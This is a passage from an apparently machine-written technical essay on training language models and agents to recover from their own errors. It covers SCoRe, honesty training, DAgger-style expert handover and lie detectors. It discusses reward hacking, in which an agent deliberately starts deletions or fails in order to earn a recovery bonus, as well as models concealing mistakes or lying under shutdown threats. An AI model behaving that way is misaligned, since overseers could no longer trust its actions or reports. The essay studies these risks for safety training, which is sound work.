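| Training | Repairs of PaLM 2's programs | Own first attempt | Own second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 53.7% | 56.7% | +3.0 |
| Supervised, saved errors | 59.8% | 56.1% | 54.3% | −1.8 |
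| SCoRe | 60.6% | 52.4% | 64.6% | +12.2 |

The two kinds of training look equally good when the model is tested on errors it didn't make, but only SCoRe helped on the model's own errors. However, the two tests use different problems, and HumanEval has only 164, so the supervised model's drop in score amounts to three problems. SCoRe also changed both the source of the errors and the training method, from supervised training to reinforcement learning.

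Current errors were not enough by themselves. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini 1.5 Flash improved both attempts at mathematics problems but not the difference between them, because it learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt, while a KL penalty keeps first attempts close to those of the original model. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement:

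$$\text{bonus} = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy rose 4.4 points between attempts, from 60.0% to 64.4%. It rose 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

The bonus would be risky for an agent. The paper recommends an *α* above 1, so a wrong attempt followed by a correct one earns 1 + *α*, more than the 2 earned by two correct attempts. The mathematics policy showed no sign of failing on purpose, since its first attempts were 60.0% correct with or without the bonus. But an agent that earned extra reward for backing out of a deletion could learn to start deletions in order to back out of them. If the trainer saves the prefix first and masks it, the reward doesn't reinforce the tokens that contain the mistake.

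In some experiments, the researchers also started rollouts from first attempts that the original model had written. They report that this could help substantially, especially when training data was limited.

### A case where foreign errors taught more

In a 2026 post on honesty training, Chaurasia, Tan and Li report a result that partly favours foreign errors. They trained GPT-4.1 on conversations in which the assistant answers a factual question, the user asks whether it lied, and the assistant admits it if the answer was wrong. One version used foreign errors, which were wrong options that GPT-4.1 had never chosen in ten attempts. The other used mistakes it had actually made. The questions and phrasing were identical, so the foreign errors differed from the model's own in the option chosen but not in style.

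Training on foreign errors carried over better to new situations than training on the model's own errors. In one test, the models were told to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on foreign errors confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. For the model trained on its own errors, the difference was only 5 points, about the same as before training. The model trained on foreign errors was also much better at disclosing a hidden goal while acting as a tutor.

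Another of their tests is closer to recovery. The researchers showed each trained model a wrong answer and asked whether it was correct.

| Training errors | Rejected foreign wrong answers | Rejected its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 89% | 27% |
| Its own | 89% | 47% |

Training on its own errors made the model better at rejecting them and no worse at rejecting errors it hadn't written. Both models still did far worse on their own errors, probably in part because a model tends to judge its own answers correct. The researchers could not reliably score the untrained model, so the size of the gap before training is unknown.

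Foreign errors also did more damage. On factual questions that the untrained model could answer, the model trained on foreign errors was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the other model. The researchers attribute this to the training, which teaches the model to give wrong answers as well as confess them, and they report that the method doesn't work without training on the wrong answers. Recovery training masks the mistake, so it should avoid most of this damage, but it might also lose any advantage of the foreign errors. The study used a single model and mostly a single random seed.

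### Handing over to an expert

Imitation learning researchers argued much earlier for training a learner on its own mistakes. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains how small errors compound. When a learner trained on an expert's demonstrations makes a mistake, it reaches a situation the expert never visited and is then more likely to make another. A learner that errs in 1% of familiar situations is off course for an average of 4.2 steps of a 30-step episode if it never recovers, and 0.3 steps if it always recovers in one step.

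In 2011, Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to deal with this. The learner acts, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far. Then the cycle repeats with the new learner. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) speculates that in many real applications, with enough data, a fixed set of expert demonstrations would be sufficient if training corrected for the shift in situations. But that correction needs samples of the situations the learner will meet, which depend on the learner itself, and the trainer lacks those samples for rare dangers.

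*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapts DAgger to agents that fix software bugs. A student model starts the task, and after a random number of turns between 0 and 30, an expert model takes over and finishes it. At the handover, the software converts the record to the expert's format without indicating that another model wrote it. In one episode, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the expert then found and fixed it. The researchers keep episodes that pass all tests, convert them to the student's format, and train the student only on the expert's turns.

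With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the expert, a 32-billion-parameter student solved 40.0% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified after training on 961 of these episodes and 2,000 complete expert ones. Training on 3,000 complete expert episodes instead gave 36.0%, or 20 fewer problems solved. When the researchers left the student's turns unmasked, the score fell to 31.8%, barely above the 31.2% it scored before this training. Prefixes the student writes itself therefore need the mask as much as prefixes from another model do. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter student, though, the mask made no difference.

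This result supports using a student's own mistakes as context. But the expert writes the recovery, so the student learns to continue its own text in someone else's style, which is the reverse of recovery training by reinforcement learning. The experiment had no condition with another model's mistakes as the prefix, and it measured solved problems rather than avoided harm. Lauffer and colleagues note that the student's turns become off-policy as training goes on, and suggest collecting data in several rounds.

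### Other cues in a model's own text

A model trained on text it wrote itself can still learn something that fails to generalise. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether earlier lie detectors had failed because they were trained on lies the model had not produced itself. They used 12 settings, such as role-play or a threat of shutdown for scoring too well, to lead open-weight models to contradict what they said under neutral questioning. They then trained Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies. The models' AUROC for telling lies from true statements rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Combining more datasets did not help.

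The detectors seem to have learned the surface form of each setting. Training on one kind of false claim of inability carried over to another, but training on factual lies did not carry over to role-play. The labels were also uncertain, and a second check changed about a quarter of them. Prefixes that the policy writes under an instruction that is later removed carry a similar risk. If the trainer uses the same reckless instruction every time, the instruction's effects on the text become a cue to danger, even though the policy wrote the text itself.

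### Checking a regenerated prefix

The trainer first checks the log-likelihood of each token under the current policy, given the context it will see in training. The trainer then compares the tokens outside the dangerous decision with those at similar points in ordinary episodes. Unusually high likelihood is a warning sign as well as unusually low likelihood, because text sampled at a cautious setting can be more predictable than the policy's normal output. An average can hide a single odd token, especially where inserted text joins the rest. When Claude Opus 4.5 explained why it suspected that the opening of an answer had been inserted, 6.8% of its explanations cited corrupted text, such as missing spaces.

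A classifier can find patterns that likelihood misses. But if it is trained to tell dangerous regenerated prefixes from ordinary episodes, it may only learn to recognise danger. The trainer should therefore use the same method to produce safe prefixes, such as ones about real test data, and train the classifier to tell them from natural safe episodes. An AUROC of 0.5 on held-out examples means the classifier found no difference. With 200 examples of each kind, chance can produce scores up to about 0.56, so detecting slight traces requires a larger test. A copy of the policy makes a good classifier, since a weaker model could miss cues that the policy can use. The results of Hopkins and colleagues suggest training a new classifier for each method of writing prefixes.

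Lauffer and colleagues measured how the difference between the student and the expert changed over an episode. They converted the record at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, then calculated the distance between the student's and expert's distributions. The distance rose sharply between about turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing, even though the student had trained on the expert's episodes. A long foreign prefix may therefore be easier to recognise than a short one, so a trainer should check regenerated prefixes at several lengths.

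The last check is whether the reworded prefix is still dangerous. A policy that rewords the database episode may add a backup, ask for confirmation or move the files instead of deleting them. Running the final command on a copy of the machine shows whether it still does the damage. For opinions, Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 guess from the inserted text alone which option it favoured, and dropped the unclear cases. Reworded prefixes also need the blind check for added hints described earlier for paired tests.

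Prefixes the policy writes itself need a separate check for variety, because the policy may produce the same mistake hundreds of times. Its episodes can also contain bad habits that don't affect whether they succeed. Lauffer and colleagues found episodes that passed all tests even though the agent had repeated an action or read files over and over. These made up 3.6% of the episodes for the larger student, and leaving them in lowered its score from 40.0% to 36.4%.

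### Mixing foreign styles

If it is impractical to have the policy write the prefixes, a trainer can use prefixes in many styles, from different people and models, so that no single writer's habits reliably predict danger. This is easier, and Setlur and colleagues' success with prefixes from another model family shows that text the policy didn't write can be useful. But these prefixes still have in common that the policy would not have written them that way.

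The earlier model of the decision to stop shows the limit. Suppose the policy gives separate weights to the danger, to each writer's habits, and to the fact that it did not write the text. With *K* equally common writers, training adjusts each writer's weight only 1/*K* as fast as the other two weights. As before, the policy starts with a 10% chance of stopping, and training ends when it stops after 95% of the dangerous foreign prefixes.

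| Dangerous prefixes in training | Stops after own-written danger |
|---|---|
| One foreign style | 38% |
| Ten foreign styles | 56% |
| Unlimited foreign styles | 59% |
| Unlimited foreign styles, with 10% own-written | 64% |
| Unlimited foreign styles, with 50% own-written | 80% |

The model's starting assumptions are invented, but the pattern follows from the gradients. Mixing styles removes the cues specific to particular writers, with little further gain after about ten styles. Adding safe foreign prefixes would weaken the response to foreign text in general but would not rule out the two-cue rule. Dangerous prefixes that the policy writes itself count against that rule as well. Using them in 10% of episodes helps only a little by the time training stops in this model, but those episodes still provide a strong signal after the policy has almost mastered the foreign ones, so longer training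 would increase the benefit.
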